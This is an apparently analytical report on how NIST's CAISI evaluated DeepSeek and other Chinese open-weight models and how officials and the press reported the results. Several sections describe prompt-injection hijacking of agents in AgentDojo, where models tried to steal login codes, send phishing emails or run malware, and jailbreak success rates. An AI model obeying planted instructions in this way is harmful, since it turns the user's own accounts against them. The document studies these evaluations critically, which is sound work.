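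Individual results from the technical report give a better idea of the scale. In one test, according to Ticong, R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models. In another set of tests, Daily Security Review reports, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model produced none. The second result can't be expressed as a ratio because the American model's rate was zero. Neither result is for R1-0528, so they can't replace the missing averages, but they suggest that the "12 times" comes from a large difference in behaviour and not from two tiny percentages.

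"Frontier" also needs a definition. The other findings refer to "U.S. reference models", which include gpt-oss and GPT-5-mini, but the hijacking finding refers to "evaluated U.S. frontier models", which may exclude them. If the term covers only GPT-5 and Opus 4, the finding compares DeepSeek's open-weight models with two closed ones, and some of the gap could reflect price as much as country of origin. The press release does include the useful qualification that the hijacked agents did their damage "all in a simulated environment".

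### Malicious requests

The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret because the press release gives both rates, 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American reference models. The ratio is again about 12, so NIST could have written "12 times" for this finding too, but readers would have learned much less from it. Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The DeepSeek range doesn't include 94%, perhaps because it covers other DeepSeek models or particular kinds of request, but the gap is very large on any of these figures.

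The 8% rate for American models was measured with "a common jailbreaking technique", which Ticong describes as public prompts. Developers can train a model to resist attacks they already know about, so the low rate shows that OpenAI and Anthropic had done this valuable work. It doesn't show how their models would hold up against someone who tries many techniques. A model that answers 8% of requests under one attack could still answer most of them under another, as the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024 under UK AISI's best jailbreak.

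CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights directly, not through a hosted service. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests and answers with separate software, so a test through its service may measure the model and the screening together. A business that builds a product on R1-0528 could add its own screening, while someone with bad intentions could remove whatever protections the weights have. NIST's 2026 report on GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, includes the caveat that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. The same is true of gpt-oss, which makes it the fairest comparison for R1-0528, but the press release gives only one combined figure for the American models.

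### "Four times as many" narratives

NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP [Chinese Communist Party] narratives" as the American models. According to Daily Security Review, the test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI scores a model by the average percentage of the listed talking points that its answers agree with, as NIST explained when it used an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking.

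The percentages are much lower than "four times" might suggest. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was about twice the American one in English and four to six times as high in Chinese. The "four times" figure covers DeepSeek's models in general, including R1-0528, which was worse than V3.1's results may suggest. NIST later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Still, an American customer would mostly use the model in English, where the difference was smaller for V3.1.

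Without these rates, readers had to guess how often DeepSeek's outputs repeated the Party's narratives. iHLS wrote that the outputs "consistently reflected" them, which doesn't fit a rate of 5% or 12%. Axios reported four times as many misleading "responses", but the evaluation counted narratives, and one response can contain several or none.

This finding also depends most on the grader's judgment. A computer can check whether a model found the right string in a hacking task, but someone has to decide whether a statement about Taiwan, for example, is a Party narrative and whether it is misleading. Then a person or another model has to decide whether an answer agrees with it. The press release doesn't explain how either step was done.

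The comparison with American models is useful because it shows that the answers aren't just what any model would learn from the internet. It can't show that American models are free of political bias, since every question was about China. NIST's word "censorship" is also slightly inaccurate for this measure, because repeating an official claim is different from refusing to discuss the subject. A user might notice a refusal but not realize that the model is repeating an official claim.

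### Behind in adoption, with downloads up 1,000%

In the first bullet point of the press release, NIST says DeepSeek lags in adoption. The last finding is that adoption of Chinese models "has greatly increased" since R1 came out, with downloads of DeepSeek's models up nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Both can be true, because a product can grow quickly and still have fewer users than its rivals. But the only number in the adoption finding is about growth, and NIST gives no figure to support the claim that DeepSeek was behind.

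An increase of 1,000% means eleven times as many. The figure is hard to interpret without the starting number, especially when the count begins in the month DeepSeek launched its best-known model. Lambert and Brand describe the download graph in CAISI's technical report as cumulative. If the 1,000% figure comes from the same data, it would have kept rising even while people were losing interest in DeepSeek, because a running total can't fall.

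Lambert and Brand found that CAISI's download totals differed greatly from their own, and that both differed from the figures published by Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models. OpenAI came first in CAISI's graph because of old models such as GPT-2, which Lambert and Brand exclude because it came out before ChatGPT. They also remove extreme daily spikes, which can exceed 10 million downloads for one model. If the finding that DeepSeek lags in adoption rests on this graph, part of the lag comes from downloads of GPT-2, which hardly anyone would choose over DeepSeek V3.1.

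Comparing models at the same age gives better evidence of a lag. In December, NIST reported that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as R1 had at that age and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1 after a month. But on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models, V3.1 had 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in its first month, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review adds that, by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models outnumbered modified versions of models from the major American providers combined. That count covers all Chinese developers, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek was ahead.

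Downloads, queries and modified versions measure different things, and American models don't lead on all of them. A company can download a model once and use it for millions of requests, while an automated system can download it every day and never run it. "Lags in adoption" is probably true if it means that fewer people use DeepSeek than use the leading American products, but it is doubtful as a statement about open-weight models.

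### The disclaimers and the 2024 standard

The technical report includes caveats that the press release omits. MeriTalk reported that CAISI called the results preliminary and described its measurements as "known to have methodological limitations". CAISI also wrote that including models in the report does not endorse them, "nor does it assert their superiority over any other model", whether on a specific task or in general. The press release also lacks the note about margins of error that both 2024 summary pages had.

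Read literally, CAISI's disclaimer denies only that including a model asserts its superiority. It therefore does not contradict the finding that the best American model "outperforms" the best DeepSeek model, though it appears to at first. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI had disclaimed the comparisons themselves, writing that they could not reliably compare capabilities. The 2025 sentence fits better with a report full of comparisons, but a reader who sees "superiority" disclaimed in one document and "lag behind" in the other is still likely to be confused.

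Some of the firmer wording was justified. CAISI had the released versions of DeepSeek's models, used more benchmarks than in 2024, and found some differences far beyond sampling error, whereas the Claude report described leads of one or two tasks. When one model answers 94% of malicious requests and another answers 8%, repeating the old disclaimer would also have been misleading.

However, the improvement came more from larger gaps between models than from better tests. Cybench, which produced the widest performance gap in the table, has the same 40 tasks as in 2024. It can distinguish 73.5% from 40%, but it's no better than before at distinguishing 49.5% from 40%. Agents also still suited some models better than others, as the dispute over SWE-bench Verified shows.

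In 2024, any ability the institutes' tests missed would have made a new model look less dangerous than it was, so the institutes had a reason to bring out its full abilities. In 2025, CAISI's main performance finding was that the model it tested was weaker than its rivals, and any ability the tests missed would have made that finding look stronger. A claim that a model "lags" therefore needs evidence that the evaluators tried as hard to bring out its abilities as those of its rivals. CAISI could have provided some by also running V3.1 with the agent DeepSeek used for its own SWE-bench score and publishing both results.

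The meaning of a low cyber score also changed. In an evaluation of misuse risks, a model that fails most hacking tasks is less worrying, so V3.1's 40% on Cybench would be less concerning than GPT-5's 73.5%. The 2025 press release, whose title refers to "Shortcomings and Risks", presents the lower score as a weakness of DeepSeek's model. It doesn't mention that the American model with the highest score would also be the most useful to a hacker who got past its safeguards.

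## National security in the DeepSeek evaluation and in the policy debate after it

Nearly all of CAISI's findings on DeepSeek are about what models did in tests. The evaluation also includes a claim about national security, and much of the political reaction was about that claim. CAISI worded it cautiously, but it was soon repeated without that caution.

### How "may" disappeared

CAISI wrote in its technical report that "the expanding use of these models may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, according to Daily Security Review. In the press release, NIST kept "may" and the same three groups but attributed the risk to the models' "shortcomings related to security and censorship". The change matters because a model that is easy to hijack harms nobody until someone builds something with it, and the report's sentence at least mentioned use. NIST then began the next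 sentence of the press release with "Despite these risks", presenting the possible risk as real.

Lutnick's statement makes a different argument from CAISI's. He infers the danger of relying on foreign AI from DeepSeek's low ranking, without mentioning hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship, but a model with lower scores is mainly a worse product. His conclusion also covers all "foreign AI", although CAISI had tested only one developer from one country. He may have meant that a country shouldn't depend on a rival for an important technology. That view is reasonable, but it would apply whatever DeepSeek's scores were.

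Lutnick went further on X. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) quotes his post, which said that DeepSeek's weaknesses "demonstrate" the danger and that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security". "Control" is an odd word here, because CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, and DeepSeek can't change or switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The word fits DeepSeek's own app and hosted service better.

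The press dropped "may" almost at once. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) appeared on 30 September, the day of the release. Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* followed two days later, and on 3 October Axios opened its article with a warning that the models "pose risks to national security". Daily Security Review quoted the sentence with "may" but still ended by calling the risks "demonstrable". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* attributes the Secretary's verb, "dominates", to CAISI, though the article also quotes CAISI's disclaimers.

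Readers could also easily miss that the hijacking tests took place in a simulated setting. NIST mentioned this at the end of the hijacking finding, well below Lutnick's statement. Daily Security Review repeated it, but MeriTalk and Tom's Hardware left it out.

The joint reports of 2024 also dealt with national security, and experts from the National Security Agency helped with the one on o1. But the institutes wrote about "dual use" capabilities, which can serve both legitimate researchers and attackers, and about misuse by unidentified people, without naming an adversary. They were concerned that a capable model from any country could help someone do harm.

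The institutes were more reluctant than CAISI to draw conclusions from jailbreaks. UK AISI's best jailbreak, given five attempts, worked on the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet about as often as CAISI's did on DeepSeek's R1-0528, though the attacks and the requests were different. The institutes wrote that such results couldn't determine the model's risks on their own, whereas CAISI connected a similar result to national security. Treating the two models differently is partly justified, because Anthropic can monitor accounts and update its model, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But the same limit applies to every open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

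### From a hijacked agent to harm

CAISI based its hijacking test on AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. When NIST described the American institute's earlier AgentDojo tests, it listed four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel, Slack and banking), each with simulated tools. The agent gets an ordinary task and finds instructions planted by an attacker in the material it reads. It then either continues the task or tries to follow those instructions.

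A lot has to happen before a result like this becomes a national security problem.

| What has to happen | What CAISI's evaluation provides |
|---|---|
| Someone who matters to national security builds an agent on a DeepSeek model | Download and query counts, which don't identify users |
| The agent has access to something valuable | Simulated tools and accounts |
| An attacker gets instructions in front of the agent | Built into every test |
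| The model tries to obey them | Measured |
| No other defence stops the action | Not measured |
| The damage is serious enough to affect the country | Not measured |

The fifth row affects how to interpret the percentages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, explains that CAISI counted attempted malicious actions even when the tools prevented the agent from completing them. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed against a real company.

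Suppose two organisations run the same agent based on R1-0528. One uses it to summarise public web pages on an otherwise empty computer. The other, a defence supplier, lets it read outside email and gives it staff passwords. The model is equally easy to hijack in both cases, but only the supplier has much to lose. The supplier could also require a person to approve every outgoing message, which would stop many phishing emails without changing the model. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), a study of attacks on an agent framework, concludes that average success rates are "insufficient on their own", because security depends on the whole path from outside content to a sensitive action.

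A low hijacking rate doesn't make an agent safe. If a model follows 3% of planted messages, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. If it follows 48%, five messages give a 96% chance. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a model that doesn't follow a message once probably won't follow a copy of it, but attackers can vary their messages. In a public competition that NIST later helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. A more resistant model is much harder to hijack, but its owner still needs other defences.

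The ranking of models can also change with the attack. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks aimed at the resources an agent uses, keeping the agent program the same and changing only the model. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This shows that American models aren't always harder to hijack, but it doesn't contradict CAISI's result, which came from older models and a different kind of attack.

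With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the missing steps are different. The model's answer has to be correct, the user has to be able to act on it, and the answer has to offer something the user couldn't easily get elsewhere. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an early 2025 article from a Washington think tank, provides evidence for one of these steps. It cites the security company Check Point, whose researchers had confirmed that criminals were using DeepSeek to write programs that steal login details. But a criminal who can't use DeepSeek could download another open-weight model and, as NIST acknowledges, get around its safeguards. The gap between 94% and 8% probably matters more for casual misuse and businesses whose customers might try a jailbreak they found online.

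CAISI's censorship test didn't measure whether readers believed the answers, or whether enough of them did to affect national security. Outside evidence suggests that censorship can spread beyond DeepSeek's own products. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence, describes its tests of Chinese models in *Guided Intelligence*. Developers who built on the models "struggled to remove" the official guidance in them. Censorship also varies between DeepSeek's models. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1, and V3 censored about 13% of them.

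The evaluation does not cover whether DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so its tests couldn't have detected this. The question is serious for anyone considering the app, and it was central to the political case against DeepSeek before CAISI published anything.

### Bills, bans and think-tank papers

American agencies had begun restricting DeepSeek months before the evaluation. The CSIS article covers early restrictions at NASA and the Navy. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP on 16 April 2025, called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee's reasons were that the app sends data to China and creates security vulnerabilities, that the model censors information, and that DeepSeek appeared to have used stolen American technology. CAISI's tests later supported the point about censorship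 but did not address the data transfers or the alleged theft.

The committee opened its April summary with a quotation from an unnamed American AI executive, who put the American lead at about three months, not 18. The committee considered DeepSeek a threat partly because it was so close behind, while Lutnick argued in September that people should be alarmed because it was far behind. Since opposite views of DeepSeek's rank led to the same conclusion, the case for alarm can't depend very much on where it actually ranked.

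Representative Darin LaHood cited the evaluation, telling Axios he hoped it would help the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and "any future legislation" against AI programs that foreign adversaries could use for malign purposes. The bill already existed, so the evaluation gave him a new argument for it. But the evaluation is only partly relevant to the bill. Judging by its title, the bill is mainly about what officials can have on their work phones and computers, while CAISI's hijacking results are about agents that developers build from downloaded weights. The censorship finding is more relevant, because an official who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan could get a misleading answer without noticing.

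In the same article, Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said the evaluation confirmed that Chinese models are "easier to subvert" and spreading fast, adding, "It's like Huawei on steroids." Americans worried that Beijing could use Huawei's network equipment to spy. CAISI had found that outsiders could easily trick DeepSeek's models into working against their users, a weakness that an attacker from any country could exploit. The comparison therefore suggests a degree of Chinese control that CAISI hadn't tested.

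On 7 October, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, used the evaluation to argue for wider export controls. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) relies mostly on evidence of DeepSeek's progress. Its author, Jack Burnham, argues that existing chip controls weren't enough, because DeepSeek's newer models were far better than its older ones and nearly equal to American models in science and mathematics. He wants the Commerce Department to restrict exports of chip design software and critical minerals, and Congress to consider screening investment in Chinese technology.

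DeepSeek's progress is real, but CAISI's benchmarks can't show what caused it. DeepSeek might have used smuggled chips, as American officials suspected, or found better training methods. Burnham, writing for FDD, acknowledges that the chip allegations are unproven, but he confuses two of the security tests. He writes that testers could easily get the models to comply with "overtly malicious user queries", such as stealing passwords or running malware. Those actions come from the hijacking test, in which the user is the victim and someone else gives the malicious instructions. He also doesn't mention that the test took place in a simulated setting.

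Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings* (2025), an entry in a database of government policies, lists the evaluation under "Cybersecurity regulation". The evaluation didn't require anyone to do anything, so the label makes it sound more like a rule than it was.

Two later documents also dealt with the spread of Chinese models, which CAISI had reported, but there's no sign that either relied on CAISI's evaluation. In April 2026, the State Department sent a cable warning every American embassy about the distillation of American models, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Beneath the Leaderboard* (2026), the department named DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers in the cable but conceded that their models were among the most used on open-source platforms. Its complaint was about copying,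 and CAISI's hijacking rates aren't evidence of that. A month earlier, the research organisation RAND had urged Washington to support American open models so that China wouldn't win over the world's developers.

### Hartford's critique

Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open models such as Dolphin, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". His main objection, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, is that the government presented vulnerability as malice. He points out that CAISI found no backdoors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly describes the hijacking results as a measure of susceptibility, not of a hidden backdoor or the developer's intent.

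NIST never claimed to have found a backdoor, so Hartford is partly disputing other people's interpretations of the evaluation. But the wording of the press release encouraged those interpretations. In it, Lutnick calls the Chinese models "adversary AI", and NIST uses a heading that says DeepSeek's models "advance" Party narratives, though it writes in the sentence below only that they "echoed" them. "Advance" suggests a purpose, which a count of matching answers can't establish.

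Hartford invites doubters to run the weights on their own computer and watch the network traffic, which he says will show that the model sends nothing anywhere. This is a good answer to the fear that the weights spy on people, but it doesn't address hijacking. A hijacked agent follows instructions in a stranger's message and sends data out through the email account or web browser its owner gave it, so it doesn't need a secret connection to China.

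Hartford also accuses NIST of deliberately blurring three situations: using DeepSeek's app, running the weights yourself, and using a copy hosted by a company you trust. Only the app necessarily sends prompts to DeepSeek. He doesn't show that the blurring was deliberate, but the press release doesn't explain that CAISI ran the weights itself, which would have helped readers who had spent months hearing about the app.

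His objection about unfair comparisons is stronger than he seems to realise. He complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral, which usually have fewer layers of protection than commercial services. CAISI did test one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives its hijacking rates, which are not in the press release.

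| What the hijacked agent attempted | R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4 (average) | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing login credentials | 37% | 4% | 27% |
| Sending phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| Downloading or running malware | 49% | 4% | 28% |

(Ticong and Daily Security Review attribute the 37% and the 48% to other DeepSeek models, but the paper gives them to R1-0528.)

The press release's "12 times" comes from averaging these rates, which gives about 45% for R1-0528 and just under 4% for the closed American models. The average for gpt-oss, the American model that people can download, is 34%, so R1-0528 was only 1.3 times as likely to be hijacked. If gpt-oss had counted equally with GPT-5 and Opus 4, the ratio would have been about three. NIST's comparison with "frontier" models is accurate, but few readers would guess from it that an American model in the same evaluation had tried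 to send phishing emails as often as DeepSeek's.

Two open-weight models are too few to show that openness explains the gap, and openness looks like a weaker explanation for jailbreaks. If the low jailbreak rates Ticong reports for American models include gpt-oss, an open-weight model could resist the attack that worked on R1-0528. Hartford, who calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", would presumably reply that other attacks work on it.

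His other explanation for the jailbreaks is that DeepSeek spent less on safety training. Later results fit the idea that training matters more than nationality. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 45% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale but only about 10% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2, from the same company. Huawei and Zhejiang University also made a version of R1 that, according to Huawei, blocks nearly all common threats. But a business choosing among the models available in September 2025 would still have wanted to know that R1-0528 was easy to jailbreak, whatever the reason.

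Some of Hartford's other complaints are less convincing. He writes that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that CAISI gave no method, but CAISI compared the cost of finished tasks and explained its choice of models. He also objects that outsiders can't check CAISI's private benchmarks. That is a drawback, but private questions are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data, and the hijacking test came from a public framework. He is right that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias.

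His last charge is that a standards body was promoting American trade. He sees nothing wrong with the government supporting American industry but thinks it should "call it what it is". The charge is hard to dismiss, because NIST's list of CAISI's duties includes protecting American technology from foreign rules. CAISI is also industry's main contact in the government, so the companies whose models beat DeepSeek's were among those it was meant to serve. These duties could easily have affected which results went into the press release and which stayed in a 69-page report, though they don't change how often R1-0528 obeyed a planted instruction.

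### The case for the evaluation

The best defence of CAISI is that it measured large differences in security and that its findings were useful. Hartford himself accepts that sending sensitive data to DeepSeek's service, the ease of jailbreaking and political bias are legitimate concerns. He calls them "engineering challenges" and advises developers to test any model they use and to add a separate program that screens prompts and answers. CAISI's rates give developers the information they need for this. A developer who knows that R1-0528 tries to obey about half of the planted phishing instructions can keep it away from email, add a screening program or pick another model. The censorship findings in *R1dacted* and from the Psychological Defence Agency also make it hard to argue that CAISI invented that problem.

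CAISI can also answer that the evaluation was part of its job. NIST wrote that the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". This is slightly stronger than the Plan's wording, but the Plan did direct CAISI to assess adversaries' models, and it would be strange to withhold the results from the businesses using them.

CAISI's mandate explains why it chose a Chinese developer and tested for Chinese censorship and not American bias, but not why the press release left out the hijacking rates for gpt-oss. CAISI had already measured those rates, and including them would have warned people downloading OpenAI's model as well as those downloading DeepSeek's.

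## December 2025 to August 2026: Chinese models described as months behind

After the first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI reported on four more Chinese open-weight models, the last jointly with UK AISI. None of these reports includes a statement from Lutnick or any other official, so the wording is the evaluators' own.

| Model (developer) | Date of report | Main comparison | What else the evaluators found |
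|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 12 December 2025 | "Still lags behind leading U.S. models" | The best Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 1 May 2026 | Behind "by about 8 months" | Cheaper than a similar American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 8 July 2026 | Similar to an American model from December 2025 | "Mixed" results on safeguards and security |
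| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 23 July 2026 | "Significantly below" leading models in cyber | Able to attack weakly defended networks |

In September 2025, NIST said DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Only the claim about performance appears in all four later reports. Only the report on Kimi K2 Thinking mentions adoption, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did better on cost than its American rival.

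### "Only a modest improvement"

NIST wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking was "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. This could mean that the improvement was largest in those areas or that it was especially modest there. The scores fit the first meaning better. On CVE-Bench, one of the two hacking tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 36.7%, so the newer model solved 38% more. In September, NIST had treated an American lead of "over 20% more tasks" as a major finding. However, the two models had the same score on Cybench, the other hacking test, so "modest" is defensible for cyber as a whole.

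NIST also wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking was below "even older models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4" at hacking and software tasks. This is correct, though GPT-5 was only about three months older. In mathematics, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 on both tests and had the highest score of any model on one of them. NIST's opening statement that the model "still lags" is not limited to hacking and software tasks.

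NIST's page also gives the censorship rates, while the September press release gave only a ratio. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. None of the three reports from 2026 includes a censorship test.

### How CAISI calculates "about 8 months"

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) expressed the gap as a length of time. This is easier to picture than a ratio of tasks solved, and it is useful for policy because it suggests how long only a few companies have a capability. But the number of months depends on a calculation in which CAISI estimates an ability score for each model, draws a line through the scores of the best American models over time, and finds the date when that line passed V4's level.

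The ability scores come from item response theory, which exam designers use to work out how good students are and how hard the questions were. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher, and to 88% if it is two units higher. CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks, then computes the values of θ (ability) and δ (difficulty) that fit the table best. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because it distinguishes tasks only by their difficulty.

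The method's main advantage is that it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. Older models were tested on benchmarks that are now too easy, newer ones are tested on harder benchmarks, and models tested on both link the two sets. CAISI could therefore put 35 models and 16 benchmarks on one scale.

In this statistical model, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e raised to the power θ − δ. If two AI models attempt the same task, dividing one's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on their difference in ability and is the same for every task. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in odds.

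GPT-5.5, the best American model in the V4 evaluation, scored 1260, and V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio is between about 11 and 18.

With 14 times V4's odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance where V4 has 50%, a 61% chance where V4 has 10%, and a 99% chance where V4 has 90%, so it doesn't solve 14 times as many tasks. The difference looks smaller still in a benchmark score, because most benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail. Suppose V4's odds of success are 100 to 1 on a third of the tasks, even on another third, and 1 to 100 on the rest. V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 69%.

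The last step is to convert points into months. CAISI found that V4, released in April 2026, performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GPT-5.5 also came out in April. If the American line rose from 800 to 1260 points in those eight months, it gained about 58 points a month. Dividing V4's 460-point gap by that rate gives eight months again, and the margin of error on V4's score equals only about half a month in either direction.

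The trend line is probably less certain than the scores. American progress was uneven. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February, and GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher two months later. CAISI gave no margin of error for its estimate of "about 8 months". In its July report on GLM-5.2, it drew shaded bands around the trend lines to show which other straight lines would also fit. It also defined a frontier model as one that scores higher than every earlier model from the same country, and started both lines at o1.

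A lag in months also measures only past progress. DeepSeek's V4 reached in April a level that American models had reached the previous August, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5 by December. That depends on whether DeepSeek can repeat the latest American jump.

### The benchmarks behind V4's lag

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it two months behind. CAISI's results for V4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 show why it put the gap at eight months.

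| Benchmark | V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
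| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and nearly tied on a fifth. It was far behind on the first three in the table, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and it used a non-public set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

One explanation is that Chinese developers train their models to do well on public tests, or that answers from those tests end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. But private tests may also measure different skills. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a whole program in another programming language, a longer task than those in most of the public tests.

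CAISI gave each of the five domains the same weight, regardless of how many benchmarks it contained. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one new benchmark each, so two tests on which V4 did badly made up roughly two fifths of its score, while three mathematics tests on which it did well made up one fifth. Weighting domains equally is sensible, but giving every benchmark the same weight would probably have shortened the lag.

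With so many choices available, it's important that CAISI "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" rather than picking benchmarks after seeing the results. This is an improvement on the 2025 press release, which gave no such assurance. Readers still have to trust CAISI on this, since the evaluation doesn't point to a dated list. A list chosen in advance can also still be unbalanced. The commitment covers the whole suite, not the chart that contrasts CAISI's results with DeepSeek's. That chart's caption describes the CAISI half as benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags".

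For the hacking score, CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond. It used the item response model to fill in the rest from estimates of V4's ability and of how hard each missing task was for other models. The result is reasonable if hacking skill is a single ability, but it would be off if V4 was unusually good or bad at the kinds of task it didn't attempt. CAISI marks the score as imputed in a note under the table but doesn't say how many tasks V4 attempted. When CAISI printed the 32% again in July, it was the only score in the results table without a margin of error.

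CAISI compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much worse than V4 nor much more expensive per token (a token is a word or part of a word). Across the seven benchmarks, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so these figures exclude the cost of tasks that either model failed.

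The result depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. In a July 2026 post on open-weight models and hacking, UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which did about equally well on the institute's hacking tasks. Tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4. V4 was about 45 times cheaper on those tasks, a difference that CAISI's comparison with a small, cheap American model couldn't have shown.

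Press coverage of the evaluation was fairly accurate. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* omits "about" from the headline but includes it in the text. The article also gives the full range of costs, but doesn't mention DeepSeek's own results or the imputed score.

### "Probably" and "mixed" in the GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most carefully hedged of the four reports. It calls GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of its release. The "probably" is warranted because GLM-5.2 and V4 scored very close to each other on most benchmarks, and V4 was slightly ahead on two. GLM-5.2's largest lead, 39% to 32%, was on the hacking benchmark where V4's score was partly imputed.

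CAISI compares GLM-5.2's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability with that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It gives no lag in months, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, which implies lags of about six and four months. The difference between V4's eight months and GLM-5.2's six is not a reliable measure of how fast China was catching up, because the GLM-5.2 report doesn't test abstract reasoning, one of the domains where V4 had done worst.

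CAISI also quotes Z.ai's claim that the model was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, and replies that it was well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. But CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. Critics of the DeepSeek evaluation had found this kind of effort missing from its software tests.

The word "mixed" covers some quite different results:

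- **Hijacking:** CAISI tried the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three ways of delivering them, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.
- **Malicious requests:** GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak.
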